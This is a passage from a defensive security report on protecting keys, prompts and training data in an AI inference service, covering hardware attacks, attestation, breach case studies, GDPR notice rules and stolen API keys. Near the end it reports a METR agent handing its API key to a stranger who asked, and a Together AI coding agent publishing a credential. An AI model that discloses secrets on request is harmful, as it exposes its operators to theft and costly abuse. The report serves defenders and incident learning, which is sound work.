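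These results come from an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, with error correction turned off. Error correction repairs or detects some flipped bits, but it can slow these GPUs by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that offered similar GPUs with error correction off by default. They did not test server GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), such as the H100 and B200, and they list the effect of confidential mode as unknown.

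GPUBreach is therefore a weak reason to distrust the example service's GPUs. Because the attacker has to run code on the same GPU as the victim, the operator can prevent the attack by reserving whole GPUs for its model servers. It should also turn on error correction wherever that is optional.

### What the vendors exclude

Intel and AMD do not plan to fix TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Nvidia's security model for confidential GPUs excludes attacks that open the chip package to probe its memory or internal connections, according to Gu and colleagues. It also excludes denial of service, because whoever controls the host can always turn the machine off.

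These exclusions weaken one of the main reasons for buying confidential computing, which is to avoid trusting the cloud provider. The hardware limits what the provider's administrators can do with software, but the customer still has to trust the technicians who can open the server. The exclusions are also a problem for companies aiming at RAND's two highest security levels, where enclaves must protect against physical attacks, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary of the requirements. Processors whose security guarantees exclude such attacks need guarded rooms and tamper detection around them.

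AMD could not use the same argument about the Milan attack, which needs only software. Shen and Qin reported the fuse weakness in April 2026, and AMD replied that no action was necessary because an attacker would first have to exploit a flaw that it had already disclosed. This reply is not very reassuring, because AMD's versioned keys were supposed to keep newer firmware trustworthy even after an attacker had broken an older version, and Shen and Qin showed that on Milan they do not.

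Nvidia said in response to GPUBreach that it might update its existing Rowhammer notice. That notice suggests that bit flips may affect several generations of Nvidia's GPUs, including Hopper and Blackwell.

### Further checks before releasing a key

The operator can make a forged attestation less useful by checking more than its signature and software measurements. The table shows how four checks perform against an intruder who uses their own machine and against one who attacks one of the example service's servers.

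| Check | Intruder's own machine | Server in the example service |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved processors | Blocks keys from any processor not on the list | No effect, because the processor is on the list |
| Location | Blocks the request if the evidence is reliable | No effect, because the location is correct |
| Minimum firmware version | Blocks processors with known flaws, but not TEE.fail or the Milan attack | Same |
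| Release quota | Limits the number of requests | Can reveal a second request under the same server's identity |

Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only specific CPUs known to be in physically secure places. The operator can record each processor's identity when the server arrives and reject any processor not on that list. This stops an intruder who buys a server and extracts its key at home, because that server's processor isn't listed. A company that rents its servers needs the list from the cloud provider, and someone has to update it whenever a technician replaces a processor.

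*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that Nvidia's attestation does not show where a machine is. It proposes identifying a GPU and its network location from timing measurements, without the manufacturer's keys. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing location checks or lists of approved processors. For the example service, it would be simpler for the data centre to sign a statement that a given processor is in its building, provided it keeps the signing key away from the servers.

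The key service should reject firmware versions with known flaws and processors with revoked certificates. However, the TEE.fail attack succeeded on a fully updated machine, and someone with a Milan processor's root seed can claim any firmware version. If a processor model has a flaw that no update can fix, the operator has to block every processor of that model.

**Release quotas.** Allowing each approved processor one key release per planned restart is safer than setting a daily limit on total releases. If 400 servers each restart once a week, the service releases about 57 keys on an average day, so a daily limit of 60 would leave room for a thief. Under the per-restart limit, an intruder who forges a server's attestation would have to request the key during that server's restart. If the intruder gets the key first, the genuine server's request fails, which should trigger an alert. Unplanned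 restarts would need a small reserve of releases or a person's approval.

The operator can also limit how much of the model each key release exposes. The example model has to run on two machines, so the operator could encrypt each machine's half of the weights under a separate data key and let each machine unwrap only its own key. A forged attestation for one machine would then expose 1 TB instead of 2 TB. To get the rest, the intruder would have to forge a second attestation for a machine that holds the other half and stay within that machine's quota.

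## Limiting what a stolen key reveals about training data and users

The example service keeps its weights in a few well-guarded places, but it keeps users' conversations in many more, because each program that handles a prompt may store its own copy under its own key. An attacker therefore needs only the least protected copy and its key to read a conversation.

### Following a prompt and a training record

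Suppose an employee of a clinic pastes a patient's letter into the example service and asks for a summary. The text arrives over an encrypted connection, and the model server holds it in memory while the model writes an answer. The application saves the conversation, and a logging program records the request so engineers can investigate faults. A cache, a temporary store that avoids repeating work, may keep the processed prompt for follow-up questions. If the clinic uses document search, the service also adds the letter to a retrieval index, which the model searches for relevant passages. A nightly backup copies most of this data.

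If the clinic has agreed, one of these saved conversations can become a training record. One program copies the letter into a raw collection, and another removes names and passwords before adding it to a training set. Unless someone deletes the raw copy, the service holds the letter both with and without the patient's name.

The storage times in the table are assumptions for the example service.

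| Copy | Key that protects it | What a thief with that key can read | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | A session key, new for each connection; the TLS private key proves the server's identity | Session key: one connection. Private key: future connections that the thief can intercept | Minutes |
| Working memory | None, or a temporary key inside the processor if the server uses confidential computing | Anyone running code in the model server's program can read prompts without a key | Minutes |
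| Saved conversation | The customer's data key | That customer's conversations | Until the customer deletes it |
| Log | A log key, often shared by all customers | Every prompt in the log | 30 days |
| Cache | Often none, or a disk key | Recent prompts from many customers | 1 hour |
| Retrieval index | The customer's data key, or one key for the whole database | The customer's documents, or everyone's | Until the customer deletes it |
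| Training set, raw and cleaned | A dataset key | Every record in the dataset | Years |
| Backup | A backup key | Everything in that backup | 90 days |

Logs are a common weak point. If the example service gives each customer a separate data key but writes full prompts to a shared log, a thief with the log key can read 30 days of everyone's conversations, about 300 million in total. The operator should either encrypt log entries under the customers' own keys or leave prompt text out of the log.

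Retrieval indexes usually store each passage with a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An attacker can often reconstruct much of a short passage from its vector, so encrypting only the text is not enough.

The operator can check the table against a real system by sending a prompt that contains a unique phrase, then searching every store, including a restored backup, for that phrase. Any copy missing from the table needs an owner, a key and a deletion date.

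### Forward secrecy

Someone who steals the service's TLS private key can impersonate the server, but usually cannot decrypt connections recorded before the theft. This property is called forward secrecy. In the current version of TLS, the customer's computer and the server agree on a session key as follows:

1. Both use the same public numbers, g and a large prime p.
2. The customer's computer picks a secret number a and sends A = g^a mod p, the remainder after dividing g^a by p. The server picks a secret b and sends B = g^b mod p.
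3. The server signs the exchange with its TLS private key, which proves that B came from the real server.
4. Both calculate S = B^a mod p = A^b mod p and derive the session key from S.
5. Both erase their secret numbers, and later the session key.

With toy values of p = 23, g = 5, a = 7 and b = 3, the two sides send 17 and 10 and both arrive at S = 14. Real connections use much larger numbers or a similar calculation on elliptic curves, which makes it impractical to work out a or b from the messages. The private key is used only to sign in step 3, so stealing it later does not reveal S. The recordings stay unreadable unless someone breaks the key agreement.

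Older versions of TLS also allowed the customer's computer to choose the secret and send it encrypted under the server's public key. Anyone who recorded those connections and later stole the private key could decrypt them all. An auditor should try to connect using this method and confirm that the server refuses.

Session tickets can also undo forward secrecy. A server gives out these encrypted tickets so that customers can reconnect faster. In TLS 1.2, the ticket contains the secret for the session, so a thief with the ticket key and a recording of the encrypted session can decrypt it. Operators who still support that version should replace the ticket key at least daily and erase the old one.

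Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, explain that a key thief who can intercept new connections can impersonate the website and read whatever visitors send until the certificate expires or customers' software stops accepting it. Forward secrecy does not protect saved copies of a conversation, which depend on other keys.

### Forged login tokens

A stolen token-signing key exposes much more than a stolen TLS key. After a user logs in, the login service issues a signed token containing the user's identity, the service the token is for and its expiry time. Other programs check the signature instead of asking for the password again.

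In the example service, a thief could write and sign a token for the clinic's administrator. The application server would accept it, have the clinic's data key unwrapped and return the conversations in plaintext, without the thief ever seeing an encryption key. Separate data keys for each customer would not help, because the thief could write a token for each of the 10,000 customers.

In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which the US government links to China, used this method against Microsoft's email service. The US Cyber Safety Review Board reported in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in 2021, but it stayed valid because the company had stopped replacing such keys by hand after the process caused an outage.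 A separate flaw let tokens signed with this consumer key open business and government mailboxes.

The intruders got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department noticed the intrusion in a detailed access log available only with a more expensive licence. The Board judged the intrusion preventable. Microsoft had still not established how the group got the key.

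The example service can reduce this risk by keeping the signing key in a hardware security module, replacing it automatically and using different keys for customers and staff. Every program should check that the key has authority over the type of account named in the token, which would have blocked Storm-0558's tokens for business mailboxes. The login service can also record each token it issues, so that a valid token with no matching record reveals a forgery. An auditor can test these rules by confirming that the service rejects a token signed with a retired key and a token for a staff account signed with the customer key.

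### Why encryption at rest does not stop an authorised reader

Encrypting stored data (encryption at rest) protects it from someone who steals a disk or copies a backup without the key. It does not stop an intruder who takes over a program that is allowed to decrypt the data, or an employee who misuses such a program. The company that runs the service can also read the data, regardless of its privacy policy, because it controls those programs and the model needs readable text.

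Confidential computing limits this access to one approved program, but an intruder inside that program can still read the prompts. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how, on 8 November 2026, an intruder used a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models, to run code on one of the company's servers. The intruder could have watched users' requests as the server processed them, "including requests running in confidential mode".

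NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had opened stored private chats, but the intruder took the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents that ran outside the protected environment, along with account details for about 100 users. Two customers' API keys were also in logs, and the company revoked them.

### The Dragos study

Customers rarely find out who reads their prompts. The security company Dragos tested this by planting bait in prompts and waiting for someone to use it. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, HD Moore (2026), the company's chief research officer, reports signs of break-ins at three providers and says some providers ignored customers' privacy settings.

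From July to November 2026, a research team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, each prompt contained bait that existed nowhere else, such as web addresses, passwords and Amazon cloud keys. The cloud keys worked but belonged to empty accounts. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that when someone logged in with one of these keys, the researchers could tell which prompt that person had read.

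Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the earliest break-in dated from mid-July, and that none of the three providers knew of the theft until Dragos told them. In the largest break-in, attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred cloud keys. They tested some keys within hours, and the planted secrets appeared in tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's cloud. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the same providers were processing them.

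Some of the stolen prompts were sent with a request for zero data retention, a setting under which the provider does not routinely store prompts or answers after processing them. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. The setting can reduce what an intruder finds in storage, but it does not stop the intruder from reading prompts as they arrive.

The Chinese edition of the same news article, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), describes two other kinds of exposure that involved no break-in. On one marketplace, the seller with the lowest bid handles each request and can turn on logging to read and keep the prompts. The sellers that Dragos traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried to log in to the researchers' test servers. In the second case, a Chinese AI laboratory's systems extracted web addresses from more than half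 of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of the requests marked for no data collection or zero retention.

An extracted web address is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a login with a stolen key, because automated security software also opens links. MiniMax, an AI developer, said its own security monitoring had saved web addresses from some requests, including zero-retention ones, and had opened some of them. It turned the feature off on the affected routes, deleted the saved addresses and found no other disclosure to third parties. The explanation is plausible, but a private link to a document can itself be confidential, and the zero-retention customers had asked for their data not to be kept.

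The study gives a minimum number of breached providers, because a thief who reads prompts but ignores the bait goes undetected. It does not show what share of ordinary prompts is leaked, because the thefts were concentrated at certain providers and times.

OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many model providers, responded on 22 November. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it said it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the addresses where providers offer particular models. It took some of these steps only as a precaution, and said nobody had broken into OpenRouter itself. It is adapting the researchers' method for continuous testing and checking whether providers forward requests to third parties.

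Another company traced a leak to a copy of customer prompts that an inventory could easily miss. Together AI, a model-hosting company, told customers in *Security event* (2026) that some prompts from June and July had been exposed. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the company had collected samples for software testing and kept them in a private repository. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential that opened the repository, and an outsider downloaded the samples, which included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

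Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advised users of three of those models to treat any confidential information they had sent as leaked. Customers of any provider can plant their own decoys, as Dragos recommends, and treat any use of one as a security incident. The example service could put a different decoy credential in each row of its data table, so that a login with one would show which copy had leaked.

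### The Fireworks breaches

Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, lost stored data in two breaches in October 2026. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarises the company's two bulletins. On 6 October, Fireworks found that an outsider had used the company's internal credentials to reach the settings of customers' evaluation jobs. These settings contained API keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. At first, the company had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' datasets or models.

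Fireworks disclosed a more serious theft in its update of 9 November. The intruder had taken secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts. Fireworks also reported a second route into its systems through a cloud provider that hosted its research machines. The provider suffered a breach on 23 October, and the next day the intruder used it "to reach Fireworks development machines", according to the notice quoted in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). The stolen material also included invoices and payment history. Fireworks blamed a criminal group that resells stolen access to AI models, but has not said how the group got the first credentials.

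The stolen credentials also opened systems outside Fireworks. David reports what three customers disclosed:

| Customer | What the intruder reached | How |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Drivers' licence data | The vendor's valid credentials for a cloud environment that Uber had built for it; Uber's alerts did not go off |
| Cursor, a coding tool | Records of coding agents' work, which contained credentials | A key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks |
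| Notion, a workspace app | Transcripts of conversations with its AI assistant | Data that Fireworks held for Notion |

The credentials in Cursor's records led to a tampered extension for Claude Code. Cursor distributed the extension for about 11 hours on 29 October. Each company traces its loss to Fireworks, but no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three.

杨 (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* that Fireworks found no evidence that prompts or answers leaked from its main model service, which does not retain them by default. However, transcripts from Notion did leak. Notion says in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) that it had used Fireworks to classify conversations for a feature that shows customers how they use AI. The transcripts were in a dataset, so the policy of not retaining live requests probably did not cover them.

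Notion says the breach affected fewer than 1% of workspaces, and that most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them. The text of a conversation can still identify its author. Notion deleted its data at Fireworks on 4 November, two days before learning that the intruder might have taken customers' data. Deleting the data earlier would have prevented the loss. Notion advised affected customers to replace any password or API key they had pasted into the assistant.

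### Comparing the mitigations

None of the five measures below stops every kind of attacker.

| Measure | Thief with one copied data key | Intruder on an application server | Provider's own administrators | Forger of login tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate key per customer | Exposes one customer | No protection if the server can use every key | No protection | No protection |
| Key held by the customer | Exposes one customer | The customer can see requests and refuse further ones | Can read data until the customer refuses access | Little protection, because the requests look normal |
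| Session key sent to verified hardware | Exposes one session | Protects prompts unless the intruder is inside the approved program | Blocks access by software, but not every physical attack | Protects other users' live prompts, but not saved history |
| Short retention | Leaves less to read | Leaves less to read, but new prompts are exposed | Works only if the provider really deletes the data | Leaves less history |
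| Destroying the key | No protection if the theft came first | Protects data whose key is already gone | Works once every copy of the key is gone | Protects data whose key is already gone |

With **customer-held keys**, the customer keeps the wrapping key in a key management service that it controls. The provider stores the wrapped data keys and asks the customer's service to unwrap one whenever it needs the data. The customer can log these requests and refuse them, for example after hearing of a breach like the one at Fireworks.

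A refusal takes effect only when the provider's servers erase the data keys they hold in memory. If they keep each key for an hour, an intruder may have up to an hour of further access. Keeping keys for less time means more requests to the customer's key service and a greater risk of an outage if that service fails. Buyers should also check who controls the key, because some products let the customer create or upload a key but keep it in the provider's cloud, where the provider may still be able to use it.

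**Session keys and verified hardware.** A customer's program can check a server's attestation before sending a prompt, then encrypt the prompt so that only the approved program inside the enclave can read it. The enclave discards the session key after answering. Administrators and logging systems outside the enclave receive only ciphertext. This is the strongest of the five against a provider that might try to read prompts, although the NEAR AI case shows what a flaw in the approved software can do. That software can also expose prompts by writing them to an ordinary log.

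**Short retention.** Backups can make the real storage period much longer than the official one. The example service deletes prompts from its log after 30 days but keeps each nightly backup for another 90. A thief with the log and backup keys could therefore read 120 days of prompts, or about 1.2 billion conversations. Cutting the periods to 7 and 30 days would reduce this to 37 days and 370 million conversations. However, engineers would have less history for investigating faults, and the operator would have fewer old backups to restore after a slow, unnoticed attack.

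**Deletion by destroying the key.** It is hard to find and erase one customer's records in every old backup. If all the records depend on one key, the operator can destroy that key and leave the ciphertext where it is:

1. Give each customer a separate wrapping key, and encrypt all of that customer's data under data keys that only this wrapping key can unwrap.
2. When the customer leaves, stop the servers from using the wrapping key and erase any data keys in their memory.
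3. Destroy the wrapping key and every backup of it.
4. Restore an old backup on a test machine and confirm that the customer's files no longer open.

Destroying only the wrapped data key stored beside the current files is a common mistake, because old backups contain more copies of it. The operator must also destroy the wrapping key, so each customer needs its own. If 100 customers share one, the operator cannot destroy it when a single customer leaves. Deleting one user's data without affecting colleagues requires a separate key for each user. With 500 users per customer, the example service would need 5 million keys.

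The method does not affect plaintext copies, such as prompts in a cache, or copies encrypted with other keys, such as the raw training collection. It also cannot remove anything the model memorised during training.

This kind of deletion is a good reason for the example service to give each customer, rather than each group of customers, its own wrapping key from the start. Logs and retrieval indexes should use these keys too. Short retention is cheap and helps against most attackers. Customer-held keys suit large customers with staff to watch the requests, and verified hardware is most valuable for medical, legal and other sensitive conversations. The service also has to protect its token-signing key, because none of the five measures reliably stops someone with forged tokens from reading saved history.

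### When encryption excuses a company from notifying people

Data protection laws are often more lenient about the theft of encrypted data if the thief cannot decrypt it. Under Article 34 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must tell people about a breach that is likely to put them at high risk. Article 34(3)(a) lifts this duty if the company had applied measures, such as encryption, that make the data unintelligible to anyone not authorised to access it. This exception no longer applies if the thief also has the key, because the thief can then read the data.

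The exception covers only notice to the people affected. Article 33 requires the company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Strong encryption with a safe key can also help show that the risk is low, but the company has to reassess the risk if it later discovers that someone took the key. Losing the only copy of a key can also count as a breach, because the GDPR's definition includes the loss or destruction of personal data.

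Section 1798.82 of California's Civil Code requires a business to notify residents if an unauthorised person acquires their unencrypted personal information, or acquires encrypted information together with a key or security credential that the business reasonably believes could make it readable. The law covers specific kinds of data, such as a name combined with a driving licence number or medical information, so a stolen conversation is covered only if it contains such data.

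| What the thief took from the example service | Does encryption excuse notice to the people affected? |
|---|---|
| An encrypted backup, with good evidence that the key is safe | Usually yes |
| The same backup, and later its key | No, from the time the company learns of the second theft |
| A credential that can unwrap the backup's key, plus the backup | Generally no |
| Conversations that the service decrypted for a forged login token | No, because the thief received plaintext |

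The Uber case resembles the last row because the intruder used valid credentials to read the licence data. David reports that Uber filed notices with state attorneys general on 10 November.

An AI service that handles data on behalf of business customers usually has to notify those customers of a breach first. The GDPR requires notice "without undue delay", and California requires immediate notice to the data's owner. The customers then decide whether they must notify the people concerned, and for that they need to know which keys protected the stolen copies and whether anyone used those keys. The example service should therefore keep its key logs for longer than it might take to discover a theft. Storm-0558 used a seven-year-old key, and Microsoft no longer had the logs to show how the group obtained it.

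## Keeping the service running when keys are deleted, withheld or abused

Destroying a wrapping key is a good way to delete a former customer's data, but an intruder can use the same command to destroy data the company still needs. An intruder can also stop the service without touching its wrapping keys, by encrypting the company's files a second time or using up the company's budget. Expired certificates and faults in the key management service also cause outages.

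### Deleting or disabling a wrapping key

Suppose an intruder takes over an administrator's account in the example service and orders the deletion of the wrapping key for the weights. The key stops working almost immediately, but customers notice nothing at first because the 400 model servers already have the weights in memory. If each server restarts once a week, about 57 fail to come back each day, and after a week none are running. If the intruder instead deletes the customers' wrapping keys, and application servers keep data keys in memory for an hour, all 10,000 customers lose access to their files within that hour.

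Cloud providers impose a waiting period before permanently deleting a key. The table compares the rules of Amazon Web Services (AWS) with those in Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* and *Key version states*.

| | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Default wait | 30 days | 30 days |
| Permitted wait | 7 to 30 days, chosen when ordering the deletion | 1 to 120 days, chosen when creating the key |
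| During the wait | Nobody can use the key, but an administrator can cancel the deletion | Same |
| After the wait | The deletion is permanent, with a few exceptions | The deletion is permanent, unless the customer imported the key and still has a copy |

An intruder would probably choose the shortest wait before deletion, which on AWS is seven days unless the owner has used a policy condition to require longer. On Google Cloud, an intruder can't shorten the wait for an existing key, but an operator who chose 24 hours could lose a key over a weekend. Google also lets an organisation set a minimum wait and require administrators to disable a key before destroying it. The example service should use at least 30 days on either cloud, with an alert that reaches someone at any hour.

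A spare copy of a key is not always enough to recover the data. AWS ties each symmetric ciphertext to the record of the key that produced it. If an intruder schedules that record for deletion and the waiting period ends, a new AWS key made from the same 32 bytes can't decrypt the old data. An operator who kept a copy of a wrapping key could therefore lose every data key encrypted with it. If the intruder deletes only imported key material and the record remains, the operator can import the material again.

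After an administrator deletes the private key of a public-key pair, programs that have a copy of the public key can keep encrypting data that nobody will be able to read. This can go unnoticed because the programs never contact the key service, so AWS can't warn them.

If the operator of the example service discovers the deletion in time, it can recover as follows:

1. Remove the stolen account's permissions, so the intruder can't delete the key again.
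2. Postpone planned restarts, because running servers still have the weights.
3. Cancel the deletion and enable the key. Both providers return a rescued key in a disabled state.
4. Compare the key's policy with a saved copy and undo any changes.
5. Restart one model server and open one customer's file before allowing other restarts.

An intruder may instead disable the key or edit its policy so that only they can use it. Nothing is permanently lost, but the owner needs an account that can still change the policy. On AWS, if the policy gives nobody permission to manage the key, the owner has to ask AWS support for help.

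The best protection is to separate administrative roles so that staff who run the service day to day cannot delete keys or remove the emergency account from a key's policy. Both clouds let a parent organisation block these actions, even for an account's own administrators. An auditor can check this by asking an everyday administrator to try deleting one test key and removing the emergency account's access to another, and confirming that both attempts fail.

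Employees also delete keys by mistake. AWS does not record how many files depend on a key, so the operator has to check its own inventory and logs. Google Cloud recommends disabling a key first and watching the logs for programs that still try to use it. If a program that uses the key runs only every three months, the key should stay disabled until that program has finished a run. Google warns that even this can't guarantee that nothing needs the key.

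### Encrypting files under the intruder's key

An intruder who can't reach the wrapping keys may still be able to hold the files for ransom. Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025) describes attacks by a criminal that the company, which sells protection against ransomware, calls Codefinger. The attacks worked like this:

1. Codefinger found leaked or stolen AWS credentials with permission to read and write files in S3, Amazon's storage service.
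2. It generated a 256-bit key and kept it on its own computer.
3. It told S3 to encrypt the victim's files with that key, using a feature for customers who prefer to supply their own keys. AWS uses such a key for the request and does not store it.
4. It scheduled the files for deletion within seven days.
5. It left a ransom note in each folder, warning that any change to the files or permissions would end negotiations.

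AWS logs only a digest calculated with the key, which isn't enough to recover the key. Codefinger did not exploit a flaw in AWS, and it needed no permission to manage encryption keys. Encrypting the weights beforehand would not have helped the example service, because the intruder could encrypt the ciphertext again without being able to read it, leaving the owner unable to read the weights.

Halcyon knew of no way to recover the data without paying. However, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025) points out that victims could restore their files if they had turned on versioning, which keeps the old copy whenever a program overwrites a file. Both can be true, because versioning restores the old copy without decrypting the new one. The credential that writes files should not be able to delete old versions, since recovery depends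 on them. S3 can also lock versions against deletion for a set period.

Halcyon recommends blocking customer-supplied keys wherever no program needs them, and setting alerts for bulk encryption and for changes to deletion schedules. It had found only two victims, so its warning of a "systemic threat" was speculative. But the method is simple, and Halcyon says other major clouds have similar features.

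To test these defences, the operator can use an application server's credential to try three things on a test folder: overwrite a file using a new customer-supplied key, delete an old version, and shorten the deletion schedule. S3 should reject all three requests.

### Expired and revoked certificates

When a TLS certificate expires, customers' software stops connecting, even though the servers and their keys still work. If the example service uses one certificate for its public address, all 10,000 customers lose access at once.

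Renewing certificates by hand is becoming impractical. The CA/Browser Forum, which sets the rules for public website certificates, limited their lifetime to 200 days in March 2026 and will cut it to 47 days in 2029. An operator with 100 certificates will then need almost 800 renewals a year. Automatic renewal should start well before the expiry date, so that staff have time to fix a failure. The operator should also check the certificate from outside its network, because the server may still be presenting the old one after renewal.

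Revoking a certificate after a compromise can also cause an outage. In 2026, OpenAI twice had to replace the certificates that sign its apps. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), on 31 March the process that signs its macOS apps downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a widely used code library. The process had access to the signing certificate and its key. OpenAI replaced both, although it concluded that the malware had probably not stolen them.

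It planned to revoke the old certificate on 8 May. From then on, macOS would block new downloads and launches of apps signed with that certificate. Older versions of ChatGPT Desktop, the Codex app, the Codex command-line tool and the Atlas browser would lose support and might stop working. The web versions and the apps for other systems were not affected.

Five days after that deadline, OpenAI announced another certificate replacement. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that malware on two employees' computers had reached code repositories containing signing certificates. This time the company had to re-sign its apps for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android, and Mac users had to update again by 12 June. OpenAI had been introducing stricter checks on new packages since the first incident, but the two computers did not have them yet. It found no malicious software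 signed with its certificates in either case.

OpenAI waited about a month before each revocation so that users could update. It could wait because macOS also checks whether Apple has notarised an app, meaning Apple has scanned and approved it. OpenAI had blocked new notarisation under the old certificates, so macOS would by default reject a fake app signed with a stolen key. OpenAI said it would revoke the certificates sooner if it saw any misuse.

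The example service's token-signing key has no such second check. In a planned replacement, the operator can give every program the new public key, start signing with the new private key, and remove the old public key once the old tokens have expired. But a thief who has the old private key can forge tokens for as long as programs accept the old public key, so the operator has to remove that public key at once and make everyone log in again. Practising the planned replacement every few months should make an emergency replacement faster.

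### When the key management service fails

If a service needs two components at the same time and they fail independently, its availability is the product of theirs:

A = A₁ × A₂

Suppose the model servers and the key management service each work 99.9% of the time. The model servers alone would be down for about 8.8 hours a year. If the service depends on both, its availability is 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998001, or about 17.5 hours of downtime a year. A third component with the same availability would raise this to about 26 hours.

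These figures apply if every customer request needs a call to the key service. In the example service, model servers call the key service only when they start. About 2.4 of the 400 servers restart in an average hour, so an 8.8-hour key service failure would keep about 21 servers, or 5%, from coming back.

Application servers call the key service more often, because they need a data key for each customer. If they keep each key in memory for an hour, a 15-minute failure of the key service affects only the keys that expire during it, about a quarter of those in use. If they keep keys for a day, it affects about 1%. But keeping keys longer could let an intruder copy more of them, and customers who withdraw access would wait longer for it to take effect, so an hour is a reasonable compromise for most customer data.

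A power cut is more dangerous than an ordinary failure of the key service, because all 400 model servers restart together and none has the data key in memory. Recovery can also stall if the key service needs the login service to check an administrator's identity while the login service needs the key service to decrypt its database. The operator can find such circular dependencies by shutting down a complete test copy of the service and starting it again from nothing.

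A second key service in another region could remove most of the extra downtime. If either service can work alone and they fail independently, both are down one-millionth of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. In practice, the same faulty update or stolen administrator account may disable both. AWS offers keys with replicas in several regions, and the owner can recreate a replica deleted by mistake. AWS won't delete the primary key while replicas remain, which gives the owner a little more time to notice an attack.

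### Stolen credentials that use up quotas and budgets

A thief with an API key for an AI model can run the model at the expense of the key's owner. Security companies call this LLMjacking, after large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots. When the thief uses up the budget or the quota (the number of requests the provider will accept in a given period), the owner's programs stop working.

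METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI models, lost a key this way in March 2026. A researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, which contained a key to METR's account for publicly available models. The server's web page was supposed to require a Google login, but the researcher had used AI to write the page's code, and a flaw in it silently turned off the login check. This left the server open to anyone for several days (METR, 2026).

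METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, and the agent revealed it. The attacker also added their own login key to the server so they could return.

The attacker used the stolen API key for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free. METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed sooner:

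- Its staff were used to heavy usage and to spurious error messages about rate limits.
- Its internal dashboard did not show every user the requests that the provider had refused for exceeding a limit.
- It was not paying for the credits, so no bill would have revealed the theft, and the provider offered no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key.

METR then revoked the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the server and added spending alerts where it could. It believes the attacker reached no sensitive information. A proxy that holds the key and counts requests would have helped more than alerts, because the agent would have had no key to reveal and METR could have set its own limit on requests.

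Criminals also sell this kind of access. Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It found that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut off access (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*).

*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes resellers who combine many stolen keys behind one address. One offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month while a victim company was charged almost $1 million. In one case, thieves made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or over 17 a second. At one call per session, that would be more than 500 days of normal use for an average customer of the example service, who has 1,000 sessions a day.

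Owners often have little time to react. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has seen criminals add an exposed credential to a resale service within minutes. In one of Google's cases, a thief created and deleted a series of short-lived accounts while watching the victim's bill, so blocking a single account would not have stopped the theft. In several of the cases, the victim had never turned on the AI services the thief used.

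Small customers are at risk too. The Hacker News (2026) cites a user who said a stolen Google Cloud key had cost them $82,314 in two days in February 2026, up from their usual $180 a month. The claim comes from an unverified Reddit post, but Truffle Security, which makes secret-scanning software, searched public web pages and found 2,863 working Google keys that could be misused this way. The company warns that a thief could also use up the owner's quota, cutting off the owner's access to Gemini, Google's AI model. Google says it now blocks leaked keys when someone tries to use them to access Gemini.

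Mandiant and Google recommend spending caps, a separate quota for each model, and API keys that work only with particular models. They also advise treating any unauthorised activation of an AI service as a critical incident. A company that doesn't use a cloud's AI services can block their activation.

Each program needs its own key and usage cap, so that a thief who reaches the cap on a stolen key stops only that program. If all of a company's programs share one capped account, the thief can stop them all. Request quotas are safer than caps that depend on billing data, which can arrive hours late. If a thief is spending $100,000 a day, a six-hour delay costs $25,000. The operator can test the limits by exceeding the one on a test key and checking that the provider refuses further requests while other keys continue to work.

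### Spare keys and the risk of theft

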